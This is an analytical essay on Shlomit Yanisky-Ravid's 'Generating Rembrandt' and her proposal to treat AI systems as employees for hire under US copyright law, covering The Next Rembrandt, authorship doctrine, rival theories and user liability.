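# Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid's "Generating Rembrandt" (2017) and the proposal to treat AI systems as employed creators

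## What does "Generating Rembrandt" propose, and what law does it build on?

Copyright is the legal right to control who may copy, adapt, distribute or publicly show a creative work. Copyright law developed around human painters, writers and composers. In *Generating Rembrandt*, Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid (2017) asked who should own a work that an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces, and who should be responsible for any harm it does.

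"Generating Rembrandt" appeared in the 2017 volume of the Michigan State Law Review, labeled "2017 Visionary Article in Intellectual Property Law". Its full title is "Generating Rembrandt: Artificial Intelligence, Copyright, and Accountability in the 3A Era ...". Yanisky-Ravid was then a senior faculty member at Ono Academic Law School in Israel, a visiting professor at Fordham University School of Law in New York, and a fellow of Yale Law School's Information Society Project. The Trademark Reporter reprinted the article in full in its *Artificial Intelligence Issue* (2024).

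Yanisky-Ravid argues that AI systems already create original works without a human deciding what the result will look like, and that existing copyright law is inadequate for such works. She therefore proposes new legislation that would treat an AI system as a creative employee or independent contractor of its user, meaning the person, firm or public body that operates the system and benefits from it. The user would own the output and be legally responsible for infringement and other harm. She rejects giving ownership to the programmers or to the AI system itself. The "3A era" in the paper's full title is her term for the present age of "automated, autonomous, and advanced" technology.

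### The Next Rembrandt

The title refers to The Next Rembrandt, a portrait of an imaginary man that a Dutch project team unveiled in Amsterdam on April 5, 2016. Yanisky-Ravid writes that experts in engineering, history and art put their knowledge of Rembrandt's method into software, which then made a new painting in his style. She reports that the team analysed about 350 paintings and collected over 150 gigabytes of digital graphics to instruct the system. She describes the Dutch bank ING as the project's operator.

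The project's press release, carried in ArtfixDaily's *A 'New Rembrandt' is Revealed in Amsterdam* (2016), and Smithsonian Magazine both support the first figure, 346 paintings. (The magazine of WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, was far off when it mentioned "thousands of works" in 2017.) The second figure is more doubtful. According to the press release, the work took more than 18 months and "resulted in" 150 gigabytes of rendered graphics, so the team produced the graphics during the project rather than gathering them at the start. Yanisky-Ravid took the number from a 2016 atp.art article by Steve Schlackman, which had already described the graphics as "collected".

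The press release also describes how people and software divided the work. The team scanned the paintings and used a deep learning algorithm to sharpen the digital files. Most of the collection was portraits, so the team chose to make a portrait and decided with Rembrandt experts that the sitter should be a white man in his thirties with facial hair, a hat, black clothes and a white collar, facing right. A facial recognition algorithm identified the geometric patterns that Rembrandt typically used for human features and generated new features from them, which the team assembled into a face and bust according to his proportions. With help from Delft University of Technology, the team then made a height map of the paint surface to imitate brushstrokes, and a 3D printer laid down 13 layers of ink. According to Schlackman, nobody on the team knew what the face would look like until the algorithm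 generated it.

ING commissioned the project, but other people built the software and ran it, so the word "operates" overstates the bank's role. Microsoft's *The Next Rembrandt* lists ING as "presenting partner", Microsoft as supporting partner, and the university and two museums as advisors. Fortune (2016) called ING and Microsoft sponsors. The idea came out of an advertising brief. An industry award entry by the agency J. Walter Thompson Amsterdam, archived by Love the Work (2016), describes ING as the client that wanted a campaign to bring its "innovative spirit" to its sponsorship of Dutch art. The technical architect, Emmanuel Flores, worked for the agency.

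### What a work needs to qualify for copyright

US copyright rests on a clause of the Constitution that lets Congress grant "Authors" exclusive rights in their "Writings". Congress used that power to pass the Copyright Act, and section 102 protects original works of authorship fixed in a tangible medium. Copyright arises automatically when someone puts the work on paper, canvas or disk.

Fixation is the simpler requirement. Copyright protects a painting but not the idea for it. Originality means that the work comes from its author and is not copied from someone else's. The work need not be novel in the patent-law sense, and Congress disclaimed any test of ingenuity or artistic merit when it wrote the Act. A painter who borrows another painter's style generally does not infringe copyright, because copyright attaches to particular works.

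The third requirement is a minimum of creativity, which the Supreme Court treated as part of originality in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991). The compilers of the telephone directory in dispute had done real work, and no other book was identical to it, but the Court held that a list of facts in an obvious order showed no creativity and so was not protected by copyright. The required level of creativity remains very low. Forty years earlier, a federal appeals court had suggested that a copyist's bad eyesight, or being startled by a clap of thunder, might introduce enough variation to make a copy protectable. Scholars still argue about how *Feist* fits with that older, more generous view, and many read it as tightening the standard.

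Yanisky-Ravid applies these tests to The Next Rembrandt. The work is fixed because it is a physical object, and it is probably original because it reproduces no existing painting. She leaves open whether a machine's process counts as creativity in the sense of *Feist*.

The human authorship requirement also limits protection to works whose author in the first instance is a human being. The Copyright Act does not state this explicitly. In 2017 the rule rested mainly on the practice of the US Copyright Office, which registers works. Under the Office's staff manual, the Compendium, examiners were to refuse a work without a human author. Schlackman quotes a passage that excludes works made by "mechanical processes or random selection" with no human contribution. He places it in the Copyright Act, but it comes from the manual. Yanisky-Ravid cites the manual's second edition, although the Office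 had issued a third in 2014. The third edition kept the rule and gave a photograph taken by a monkey as an example of a work the Office would not register.

The manual does not have the force of law, and few court decisions had addressed the point. The closest one that Yanisky-Ravid discusses is *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), about a book that both sides attributed to celestial beings. The appeals court noted that the Act does not expressly demand a human author, but it still required "some element of human creativity" and found it in the people who had selected and arranged the revelations. The first federal court ruling on a picture that its owner credited entirely to an AI system came in 2023, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*.

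### Work made for hire

Ordinarily, the person who makes a work is its author and the first owner of its copyright. The main exception is work made for hire, the doctrine Yanisky-Ravid wants to extend to machines. Under section 201(b) of the Copyright Act, the employer or other person for whom someone prepared the work is "considered the author" and owns all the rights, unless the parties have agreed otherwise in a signed document. The hirer therefore owns the copyright from the start, rather than buying it from the maker.

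Section 101 provides two routes to this result. The first covers a work that an employee prepares within the scope of his or her employment. The second covers works that someone specially orders or commissions from a person who is not an employee, and it is much narrower. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Made for Hire*, a guide for people registering works, sets out the conditions: there must be a written agreement, all parties must sign it, it must state expressly that the work is made for hire, and the work must belong to one of nine categories. These are:

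- a contribution to a collective work, such as a magazine or an encyclopedia
- a part of a motion picture or other audiovisual work
- a translation
- a supplementary work, such as a foreword, a map or an index to someone else's book
- a compilation
- an instructional text
- a test
- answer material for a test
- an atlas

When a newspaper's staff journalist writes an article as part of her job, the newspaper is the article's author in law, with no special paperwork. If the newspaper pays a freelance painter for a portrait of its founder to hang in the lobby, the painter is the author and owns the copyright, even if both signed a paper calling the picture a work made for hire, because a lobby portrait is in none of the nine categories. The newspaper owns the canvas but gets the copyright only if the painter transfers it. Had the newspaper ordered the picture as an illustration for its weekend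 edition, the picture could count as a contribution to a collective work, and a signed agreement would then have made the newspaper the author.

Much therefore depends on who counts as an employee, a word the Act does not define. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989). In 1985 the Community for Creative Non-Violence, a Washington organisation that campaigned against homelessness, wanted a sculpture of a modern Nativity scene with a homeless family huddled on a steam grate. It engaged James Earl Reid, a Baltimore sculptor, who donated his labour and agreed to keep other costs to $15,000. They signed no contract and never mentioned copyright. The organisation supplied the concept and the title. Its members steered Reid towards reclining figures and insisted on a shopping cart instead of the suitcases or shopping bags he had proposed.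 After the display closed, the two sides disagreed over a plan to tour the statue, and each filed a copyright registration.

The trial court sided with the organisation because it had been the motivating force behind the statue and the result was what it, not Reid, wanted. The appeals court reversed, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal. Lower courts had read "employee" in four different ways. Some counted anyone whose hirer had the right to control the product, while others required the hirer to have actually exercised that control. The Ninth Circuit counted only formal, salaried staff. The justices chose the fourth reading, which gives "employee" its meaning in the general common law of agency, the judge-made rules on when one person acts for another.

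They objected to the first test because anybody who commissions a work has a right to specify what it should be, so many commissioned works would fall under the employee branch and the nine categories would rarely matter. Under the actual control test, nobody could tell until late in the job, perhaps not until it was finished, how closely the hirer would supervise, but Congress had wanted the parties to know at the outset who would own the result.

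Under the agency test a court considers the hirer's right to control the manner and means of the work, along with a long list of other factors, none of them decisive:

- the skill the work requires, where the work happens and who supplies the tools
- how long the relationship lasts, and whether the hirer can assign further projects
- how far the hired person decides when and how long to work, and that person's role in hiring and paying assistants
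- the method of payment, employee benefits and tax treatment
- whether the hirer is in business, and whether this kind of work is part of that business

Reid was a skilled sculptor who worked for less than two months, with his own tools, in his own studio in another city. Apart from the deadline, he set his own hours, and the organisation could not assign him other work. He was therefore an independent contractor, however closely its members had directed the look of the statue. The statue did not qualify under the commissioned branch either, because sculpture is not among the nine categories and there was no written agreement. The organisation could still try to show that it was a joint author, a question the appeals court had sent back to the trial court.

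Work-for-hire status also changes how long copyright lasts. The ordinary term is the author's life plus 70 years. For a work made for hire, it is 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first. If the staff journalist's article came out in 2017, it stays in copyright until 2112, no matter when she dies. If the painter finished the lobby portrait in the same year and died in 2040, his copyright would run until 2110. If he had signed his rights away, he could in certain cases cancel the grant 35 to 40 years later, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. Grants of rights in works made for hire can't be canceled this way.

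Schlackman had already applied the work-made-for-hire doctrine to The Next Rembrandt in his article on atp.art. He reasoned that ING would hold the copyright if each member of the team had signed a work-made-for-hire agreement and if the painting could qualify as a compilation or perhaps a contribution to a collective work. He assumed that such agreements existed but cited none. In his analysis, the hired creators are all human, and the software is something they made. Yanisky-Ravid repeats this analysis and then asks whether the party that hired the team would also own the paintings the system itself generates.

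## Are AI systems authors, and who else could own what they make?

Yanisky-Ravid's proposal depends on the claim that some machines make creative works that no person has authored. If a person did author the work, ordinary copyright law already gives it an owner, so a new model is unnecessary.

### What makes an AI system creative?

In Part I, Yanisky-Ravid contrasts two kinds of software. An expert system applies rules written by people and can use only the facts that people put into its knowledge base. She calls such programs "quasi-AI" because they cannot learn and mostly do what their programmers specified. An artist who uses one is using a tool. A neural network is a web of simple units, each of which responds more or less strongly to its input, and it learns through training. People show it many labelled examples, and it picks up patterns in them and improves with more data. Nobody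 tells it which patterns to look for, and its builders may not understand the ones it finds. She concludes that a network could learn to paint and then produce a picture "whose creative content is not the result of any human intervention".

She then lists ten features that AI systems can have, and holds that the art-making ones have all ten to some degree. The features overlap, as she admits, and they fall into four groups:

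- Output: the system is creative, meaning that it makes new works instead of copying old ones, and its results are unpredictable, at least to its programmers.
- Independence: it is autonomous, so it can carry out a high-level task without outside intervention, and it has "free choice" among alternatives, such as which colour to use.
- Learning: it collects data from outside, improves through feedback, and keeps evolving as new data bring out new patterns.
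- Purpose: it has goals, it is rational in the sense of picking whatever is likeliest to achieve them, and it is efficient, since it handles far more data than a human brain can.

Much of this list has little to do with authorship. A route planner has a goal, collects traffic data, chooses among alternatives and does it all faster than a person, but nobody calls it the author of the route. Creativity can't count as evidence either, because it is what the list is meant to explain. "Evolving" is a poor description of most current image generators, whose internal settings stay the same between releases however many pictures people request. That leaves autonomy and unpredictability. If nobody directed the details of a picture and nobody could have foreseen them, it is at least fair to ask which human authored it.

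### The trouble with e-David

The article opens with e-David, a painting robot from the University of Konstanz in Germany. It has an arm, five brushes and a camera, and its software uses visual feedback to work out where the strokes should go. Yanisky-Ravid writes that e-David makes "autonomous and unpredictable decisions" about shapes, colours, light and shadow, and that it takes new photographs to paint from. The robot was a popular example, and Gervais (2019) listed it in *Can Machines be Authors?* among the machines "laying siege" to intellectual creativity.

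In Part V, however, Yanisky-Ravid calls e-David a quasi-AI system. She explains that its creators must directly program all of its "creative" faculties, and that copyright probably covers its pictures already, because people set its goals and give it feedback. So by her own account e-David, the robot on her first page, is not an example of the problem she wants to solve.

AARON, the artist Harold Cohen's painting program, is no better an example. Yanisky-Ravid cites it in a footnote as one of the more sophisticated systems her article is about. But *Authors and Machines* (Ginsburg and Budiardjo, 2019) describes a program that Cohen supplied with lists of objects and body parts, the relationships between them, and rules of form, which makes it an expert system in Yanisky-Ravid's sense.

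Neural networks do fit her description, but she wavers on whether creative ones exist yet. She presents them as the new standard in Part I but writes of a "hypothetical" learning system in Part V. That is weak support for an article whose title announces that the human-like authors "are already here". The weakness matters less now than in 2017, because neural networks produce enormous numbers of pictures, songs and stories, and their users often specify very little of the result. These works supply the example she lacked, but whether they show that no human is the author is a separate question, and two sets of critics have denied that they show machines to be authors.

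### Do people still do the authoring?

Ginsburg and Budiardjo define authorship as conception (forming a detailed creative plan) plus execution (turning the plan into concrete form). An author may delegate the execution. Alexander Calder was the sole author of his monumental sculptures even though welders built them, because the welders followed his design. A general idea is not enough for authorship, though. When the Little Prince in Saint-Exupéry's story tells the aviator to draw him a sheep, the aviator is the author of the drawing. Had the boy specified the colour, the length and curl of the fleece and the openness of the eyes, they might have shared authorship.

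In their view a computer is like Calder's welders, but follows instructions even more strictly. It can't go off on a "frolic" of its own, as the old cases on agents put it, because every step comes from an instruction that a person wrote, including any instruction to behave randomly. This remains true when the system learns, because programmers still define the problem, choose and clean the training data, decide what the system should look for, and set the measure by which it improves. It also doesn't matter that they can't explain the resulting model. Jackson Pollock didn't need to understand gravity to be the author of his drip paintings, and a photographer doesn't need to know how a camera turns light into a file.

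Ginsburg and Budiardjo conclude that a machine's designer can be the author of what it creates when the user just pushes a button and makes no creative choices. Yanisky-Ravid argues the opposite. Cohen used to leave AARON running overnight and go through about 150 pictures in the morning. On Ginsburg and Budiardjo's theory, he was the author of every one, including those he threw away. He would also be the author of pictures that AARON made after his death. Cohen died in 2016, so under the ordinary term of life plus 70 years, a painting that AARON made in 2066 would get 20 years of protection, and one from 2087 would get none.

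I think the theory works well for AARON, where one man spent decades putting his ideas about painting into code, but much less well for a general-purpose image model. The developer of such a model chose the training data and the measure of success, but had no plan for the particular picture a user requests. The user who types six words is like the Little Prince asking for a drawing of a sheep. Ginsburg and Budiardjo accept that when the designer and the user are both too remote from the result, the output is "authorless". Yanisky-Ravid's problem therefore remains, despite their objection, in a narrower form, because there can be works without a human author even if machines have no creativity.

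Their case against machine authorship is also dated. In 2019 they could write that computers cannot form creative plans of their own to guide their work. Current systems routinely plan a story or an illustration, carry out the plan and revise it. One can still trace the whole process back to the people who trained the system, but the objection is then about where the plan came from rather than the lack of one.

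Craig and Kerr (2021), in *The Death of the AI Author*, call AI authorship a "category mistake". They see authorship as a relationship in which a person addresses other people and, by doing so, develops a self and social ties. Better machines could never overcome this objection because, as they stress in the abstract of their earlier draft, the mistake concerns what an author is rather than what machines can or will be able to do.

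Craig and Kerr's account is attractive as an explanation of why people value writing and painting, but it fits poorly with the copyright rule on works made for hire. Under that rule, a newspaper company is the author of its staff's articles, though a company has no self to cultivate. Craig and Kerr could fairly answer that a human journalist still wrote each article. Yanisky-Ravid's best reply is that her argument doesn't require the machine to be an author in their sense. It requires only a work that people value and would copy, with no legally identifiable human maker. Her description of machines as "talented authors" goes further than that, and is the part of "Generating Rembrandt" most exposed to their criticism.

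### The machine as owner

Yanisky-Ravid calls the AI system the creator, so she has to explain why it should not own the work. She sets out two arguments that it should. On the personhood view, AI systems resemble people in intelligence, independence and perhaps consciousness, and should have rights as people do. She quotes the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen, who sees a warning in the history of denying rights to certain humans. The corporate view does not depend on whether a machine is conscious, because a company is not conscious and still owns property, pays taxes and can commit crimes.

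Yanisky-Ravid writes that many scholars have recently come to support independent legal status for AI. On copyright, however, Grimmelmann (2016), in *There's No Such Thing as a Computer-Authored Work*, found that most of the older writers he surveyed "sensibly conclude that computers are not authors, for now at least". She also makes the law professor Ryan Abbott, one of her main sources, sound more radical than he is. She cites him several times for the view that AI should hold patent rights in its inventions, but another of her footnotes quotes him as saying that "a computer's owner should be the default assignee". Abbott would name the computer as inventor and give the patent to its owner.

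Her reasons for refusing are mostly practical. A computer cannot sue for infringement or sign over its rights, and it has no lifespan from which to count the ordinary copyright term. Above all, she fears a loss of human control, with nobody responsible for what the system does. The point about suing is weak by itself, since companies and small children also go to court through representatives, and a legislature could appoint one for a machine. The point about responsibility is stronger, because a company has assets to pay damages and directors who can change its conduct, and an AI system has neither unless somebody supplies them.

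### Eight other candidates

Yanisky-Ravid then lists the people and bodies who might own the output instead:

- the programmers
- the trainers or data providers
- the feedback providers, who tell the system which results are good
- the owner of the AI system
- the operator who activates it
- the buyer of the product
- the government
- the public

In her multi-player paradigm, Yanisky-Ravid argues that so many parties contribute to an AI system that none of them is the main contributor to what it makes. Each additional contributor weakens the link between the programmers and the finished picture. She concludes that none of the players is entitled to the work under existing law. She writes that data and feedback providers are crucial but are not authors, and that "only one figure—the programmer" remains to be considered.

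When Yanisky-Ravid eliminates candidates for authorship, she gives no reason at this point for passing over the system's owner, its operator or the buyer. Yet she later awards the copyright to the operator, whom she calls the user. The most charitable reading is that she is asking two different questions, and that nobody on the list qualifies as author under present law, while the user would be the best choice under a new law. But then the multi-player paradigm gives no reason to favour the user, who is also one of the many players.

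The large number of contributors also does little to show that ownership can't be settled. Hundreds of people work on a film, and the producers usually settle who owns it before shooting begins, through employment, signed agreements and transfers of rights. The companies that build and supply AI models can do the same with their programmers and trainers, and their terms of service can pass on to users whatever rights exist in the output. Yanisky-Ravid herself notes that a single entity included all the players in The Next Rembrandt. Cohen was AARON's programmer, trainer and operator.

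So contracts already deal with much of the many-contributors problem, although the artists whose pictures went into the training data have often signed nothing. Contracts can also only divide up rights that the law recognises. If a picture has no human author and hence no copyright, no agreement between developer and user will stop a stranger from copying it. The obstacle to Yanisky-Ravid's proposal is the human authorship requirement, which would apply even if one person had built the whole system.

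### The piano and the monkey

Yanisky-Ravid uses two comparisons to argue that programmers in particular do not own what an AI system makes. In one, Z plays a melody on a piano that A designed, B manufactured and C owns. The melody belongs to Z, and A and B have no claim to it. By the same reasoning, the people who write an AI system's software own the software but not the pictures it produces.

This is persuasive about A and B, but it also leaves C with nothing. That is awkward for Yanisky-Ravid whether she puts the AI system or the user in Z's place. If the AI system is in Z's place, as it must be if it is the autonomous creator, then a user who bought the system is in C's place. If the user is in Z's place, the AI system is merely the piano, and the user is an author in the ordinary way, without new legislation.

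The other comparison is a real dispute over a photograph that a monkey took of itself on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, using a camera that belonged to the nature photographer David Slater. The animal rights group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals sued on behalf of the monkey, which it called Naruto. In January 2016 a federal judge held that the monkey could not own the copyright, and in 2018 an appeals court agreed that animals cannot sue under the Copyright Act. Yanisky-Ravid uses the case to argue that supplying the equipment does not make someone the author. But Slater owned the camera and brought it to the island, and he did not make it, so he resembles the user of an AI system far more than its programmer. If the analogy holds, neither the machine nor its user gets the copyright.

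Yanisky-Ravid makes an exception for some users. Pressing a button on a random music generator earns no copyright, she writes, but choosing the instruments, key, tempo and style may make the resulting piece the user's own creative work. That seems right to me, and it means that the users with the strongest claims can already make them under existing law.

### A case that was not about computers

Another argument for the programmers is that a program's output is a derivative work, an adaptation of the copyrighted code. Yanisky-Ravid answers that this becomes less plausible as the computer produces more independently. She also cites *Goldstein v. California* (1973) and attributes to the Supreme Court the conclusion that a computer usually needs significant human input to generate art, a claim she repeats in Part III.

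*Goldstein* was a tape piracy case, and the Court set no rule about computers. The defendants had copied commercial recordings for sale, and the justices had to decide whether California could punish them for copying recordings that federal copyright did not cover. Yanisky-Ravid presents the phrase "any physical rendering of the fruits of creative intellectual or aesthetic labor" as an interpretation of the authorship requirement in the Copyright Act, but the Court was explaining how broadly one may read "Writings" in the Constitution. She had quoted a better authority a few pages earlier. In 1978, a national commission advising Congress on new technology compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter, an "inert instrument" that works only when a human sets it going. Her argument against programmers still stands despite the error about *Goldstein*.

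### Why reward a machine or its programmer?

Part III moves from existing law to the reasons for having copyright. American lawyers mostly justify copyright by arguing that exclusive rights encourage people to create and publish, and that the public gains more from the extra works than it loses by paying for them. Yanisky-Ravid observes that a machine needs electricity, materials and perhaps an internet connection, but no incentive to create. Giving it exclusive rights would restrict the public without producing more art.

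Programmers do respond to incentives, but Yanisky-Ravid points out that they already have copyright in their code and possibly patents on the machine. Also giving them rights in pictures they neither made nor foresaw would reward them for creative work they hadn't done. Even if the code is worth little when nobody can own its output, programmers would not need to hold those rights themselves, because they could charge more for software whose output buyers could protect.

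Continental European lawyers rely more on two other theories. Under the personality theory, copyright protects the part of an author's self that goes into a work. Under the labour theory, which goes back to John Locke, people deserve the fruits of their work. Yanisky-Ravid argues that a machine does not need anyone to recognise its personality or effort. She briefly considers giving programmers the output as recognition for the great accomplishment of building the system, but decides against it because the artistic accomplishment in a given picture is not theirs.

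Yanisky-Ravid calls the labour theory irrelevant to machine creators, but a few sentences later she allows that it can partly support a firm's claim to the output because of the firm's investment. If investment counts as labour, it is hard to see why a developer's investment should not count too, especially since training a large model costs far more than using one.

### The option of no owner

All of this supports the last candidate on her list, the public. A work in the public domain has no copyright owner. Whoever ran the AI system could still sell prints of the picture, but could not stop anyone else from doing the same. Goold wrote in *Artificial Authors* (2020) that an "important and perhaps dominant strand of the literature" finds AI-generated works generally ineligible for copyright under traditional principles.

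Yanisky-Ravid concedes much to this view. She expects plenty of machine-made art even without copyright, and she thinks denying protection is unlikely to change the existing system much. Denying it would probably require only a clarification by the courts, whereas her own model needs a new statute. She objects that a work without an owner has nobody who both benefits from it and is responsible for it.

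*Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles, 2025) summarises the debate over copyright protection. Supporters expect protection to encourage the development of AI and help users make works they otherwise couldn't. Opponents fear that it would devalue human creativity, flood the market with poor work and concentrate power in a few hands. Leaving AI-generated work in the public domain also gives people a reason to hide how much of a work a machine did, because only human work earns copyright, and a finished picture often gives no reliable sign of the machine's share.

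### Whom would the public choose?

Lima and colleagues used a juried exhibition of AI art to study what 432 people without legal training thought about ownership. Some participants made pictures with an image model, some judged other people's pictures, and some did both. The ten best entries won money and a place on a public website. The researchers asked participants how much creativity, effort and skill the pictures had taken, who their authors were, and who should have the rights to display and copy them.

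Participants thought that making AI art took creativity and effort, though not necessarily skill. They most often chose the AI model's users and the artists whose works it was trained on as authors and rights-holders. They were less likely to choose the model itself or the company that developed it. Yanisky-Ravid would welcome the support for users and the weaker support for developers. But she had dismissed data providers in a sentence, saying they are not authors, and the participants disagreed. Opinion in one experiment can't settle who deserves a copyright, but it does suggest that many people would find a law giving all the rights to the user unfair to the artists.

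The people who had made the pictures rated their own entries generously when prize money depended on it. Yet the evaluators were more likely to call them authors than they were to call themselves authors. Lima and colleagues suggest the creators may have realised that an author can be liable for a work as well as profit from it.

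## How would the model work, and would it make users accountable?

In Part IV, Yanisky-Ravid proposes that users hold the copyright and, in return, be responsible for the work's consequences. Her version of work made for hire treats the AI system like a staff journalist and the user like the newspaper that employs the journalist, so the user is legally the author of what the system creates.

### Who is the employer?

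Yanisky-Ravid admits that the employer may be hard to identify. In many cases, she writes, it will be the user who operates the machine and tells it what to paint or write about. The user may also take the financial risk of buying or hiring the machine and supply it with energy and materials, hoping to sell what it produces. The system's owner can also qualify as the employer if better placed to control the works.

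Somebody who buys a painting robot, plugs it in and tells it to paint owns the system, directs it, pays for its electricity and carries the financial risk. When a firm rents access to a model that runs on the developer's servers, the firm writes the prompt, but the developer owns the system, pays for the electricity and carries much of the financial risk. Yanisky-Ravid presumably means the firm, since she argues at length against programmers, but what she says about risk and energy fits the developer at least as well.

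The model needs new legislation. Congress would first have to recognise that a work can have copyright although no human created it, which Yanisky-Ravid calls a "fundamentally new component". She also wants to add a "tenth missing category" to the nine kinds of commissioned work. Unlike the existing nine, it would cover any kind of work made by an AI system. Adding the category wouldn't be enough, because a commissioned work needs a signed written agreement and an AI system can't sign one.

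The fixed copyright term for works made for hire would at least suit AI systems, because it doesn't depend on when the creator dies. A picture published in 2026, for example, would stay in copyright until 2121.

### What was new in 2017?

Yanisky-Ravid writes that "no one has yet seriously considered" the solutions that copyright law holds for the accountability of AI systems, but other scholars had already considered its solutions for ownership. Pamela Samuelson argued in *Allocating Ownership Rights in Computer-Generated Works* (1985) that giving the rights to the program's user was the best practical solution. In *Coding Creativity* (2012), Annemarie Bridy proposed applying work made for hire to machine-made works. Robert Denicola argued in *Ex Machina* (2016) that the law should recognise the user who initiates a computer-generated work as its author and owner.

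Yanisky-Ravid cites all three, but none of them in Part IV, where she sets out the model. In one footnote she cites Denicola to support the view that programmers own the output, then correctly reports that he favours users. Her main addition is the claim that ownership will make users accountable.

### Advantages and drawbacks

She claims five advantages for the model:

- It acknowledges that AI systems are creative and independent, while present law keeps looking for a human behind them.
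- It encourages people to use these systems efficiently and to sell what they make.
- It closes the "accountability gap" by making users responsible, which she considers the most important benefit.
- It adapts an existing doctrine instead of discarding copyright law.
- It gives users a reason to operate AI systems carefully, which helps to keep the systems under control.

Yanisky-Ravid acknowledges the model's drawbacks but leaves several questions open. She asks what happens when a system makes something outside the scope of its "employment", or something that copyright doesn't cover, and how the model would apply in France, where she notes that creative employees keep their rights. She also concedes that the usual rationale for work made for hire fits AI systems badly. A record company finds talent, builds a brand, runs a studio and pays sound engineers before it has a song to sell. The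 user of an AI system only has to buy the machine and supply it with materials, so a new legal framework to encourage such users may not make sense.

Yanisky-Ravid calls the model flexible because accountability can change with the circumstances and other parties may have caused the damage. This flexibility is sensible, but it weakens her claim that the model places responsibility on "clearly identifiable" people or firms.

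### A fox on a catalogue

Suppose a furniture company subscribes to an image generator, and an employee asks it for a picture of a fox reading under a lamp. The result closely copies an illustration that an artist published years ago and that the developer used to train the generator. Nobody at the company has seen the illustration. The company prints the fox on the cover of 5,000 catalogues.

Under present US law, the company has no copyright in the picture if the employee contributed only that short request. It is still liable to the artist, regardless of who owns the generated picture, because it prints and distributes the fox, which only the artist may do or permit. Lawyers call this direct infringement. Copyright liability doesn't require an intent to infringe, as Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Intent does affect the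 damages, which can reach $150,000 per work for wilful infringement.

Under the model, the company would be the author and owner of the picture, and it would still be liable for the catalogues. The artist gains nothing from the change. The company gains a right to stop others from copying its cover, but that right may protect very little. Section 103(a) of the Copyright Act denies protection to any part of a work that unlawfully uses someone else's copyrighted material. Unless Congress changed that rule as well, the company would own only what the generator had added to the artist's fox. The user would therefore get little ownership in return for accountability in the cases where accountability for infringement matters most.

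### Why give users a monopoly?

If machines need no incentive and users have few costs, it is hard to see what the public gets in return for giving users exclusive rights. Prices today support Yanisky-Ravid's own doubts. The music generator Suno charges $10 a month for 500 songs or $30 for 2,000, according to LG München I (2026), a judgment of the regional court in Munich. That is two cents a song or less, and users don't need 95 years of exclusive rights to recover that cost. A user might spend a significant amount on choosing and promoting one of 500 songs, but the model would give the other 499 the same protection.

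"Generating Rembrandt" proposes that pictures made by AI systems should have owners. But in a companion article on patents from the same period, Yanisky-Ravid and Xiaoqiong (Jackie) Liu proposed leaving inventions made by AI systems without patent protection. A machine needs no more incentive to paint than to invent, so incentives can't explain why the picture should have an owner and the invention shouldn't.

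In *Copyrightability of Artworks Produced by Creative Robots and Originality* (2018), Yanisky-Ravid and Velez-Hernandez call for a formal, objective test of originality based on how an audience interprets a work and how closely it resembles earlier works. The test would make it easier for machine-made art to qualify as original, and "Generating Rembrandt" relies on it. But Yanisky-Ravid and Velez-Hernandez also argue that creative robots "are capable of holding copyrights" in their art, while "Generating Rembrandt" gives those rights to the user.

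Her better answer is that ownership brings responsibility. She takes this idea from *The Liberal Commons* (2001), an article by the property scholars Hanoch Dagan and Michael Heller. On her reading, owners have a right to keep others out but must also use their property with consideration for other people. Applied to AI, this would "bind together" the benefits and the burdens, so that whoever profits from a system's work is also accountable for it.

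This is a reasonable account of what owners owe to others, but it doesn't follow that non-owners owe nothing, or that a legislature has to grant property rights before it can impose a duty. Drivers must take care on roads they don't own. Suppose the furniture company gives up its copyright in the fox. If liability follows ownership, the company thereby escapes the artist's claim. If the company is still liable, its liability never depended on ownership. Yanisky-Ravid accepts, when she discusses alternatives such as strict liability, that accountability "is not necessarily connected to ownership".

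### Does an employer answer for its machine?

Yanisky-Ravid writes that under work made for hire, the hirer has "the responsibility for and the accountability over" the creator's actions, including infringements. But the doctrine determines who owns a work, not who pays when the work infringes. Her footnote doesn't support her claim, because it cites two sections of the Patent Act about which inventions qualify for a patent and a history of the law on employee inventors.

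Under respondeat superior, a rule in the law of agency, employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit within the scope of their jobs. If a staff illustrator at the furniture company had copied the fox for the cover, the company would be liable even if her managers knew nothing about it.

The rule generally doesn't cover independent contractors, so someone who hires one is usually not liable for the contractor's torts (civil wrongs), though there are exceptions, such as for especially dangerous work. Copyright law also has a rule called vicarious liability, which can apply to someone who profits from another person's infringement and fails to use a right to stop it. Merely hiring the infringer isn't enough. If the sculptor James Earl Reid had copied another artist's figures in his Baltimore studio, the organisation that engaged him would not have been liable just for hiring him,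 but it could still have been liable for displaying the copy.

Yanisky-Ravid uses "employee" and "independent contractor" almost interchangeably. This matters little for ownership, because her proposed statute would give the user the copyright in both cases. It matters for tort liability, because employers are generally liable for torts their employees commit at work, while those who hire independent contractors generally are not liable for the contractors' torts. She compares an AI system to a contractor when it acts autonomously, so greater autonomy strengthens her case that the system is a creative author but weakens the usual reason for holding its hirer liable.

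The analogy has another gap, because an employer or hirer answers for a wrong that somebody else committed, and software can't commit one since it is not a legal person. A statute would have to treat the system's acts as the user's. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law can use agency principles to attribute an AI system's conduct to others without making the system a legal person. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, they might include developers, deployers or integrators as well as users. Such a rule would work just as well if nobody owned the output.

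Yanisky-Ravid hopes her model will also help with harms outside copyright, such as driverless car crashes, because AI systems consist of copyrightable software. But a crash produces no creative work for the user to own, and the copyright in the car's software normally belongs to its developer, whom she wants to spare from liability.

### Who could have prevented the copying?

The model can make people operate AI systems more carefully only if users can prevent the harm. Yanisky-Ravid rejects ordinary strict liability (liability without fault) for individuals, calling it "unjust and inefficient" because AI systems are autonomous and unpredictable. Yet under her model, users would be accountable for output that is just as unpredictable to them.

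The furniture company could have run an image search before it printed the catalogue, or used a different picture. But it couldn't inspect the training data or know that a request for a fox would reproduce a particular illustration. The developer could have compared the output with its training images. Ayres and Balkin propose that developers be required to take reasonable steps of this kind before they can rely on fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. These steps might include filtering outputs, blocking prompts that contain unlicensed works, and removing content when copyright owners ask.

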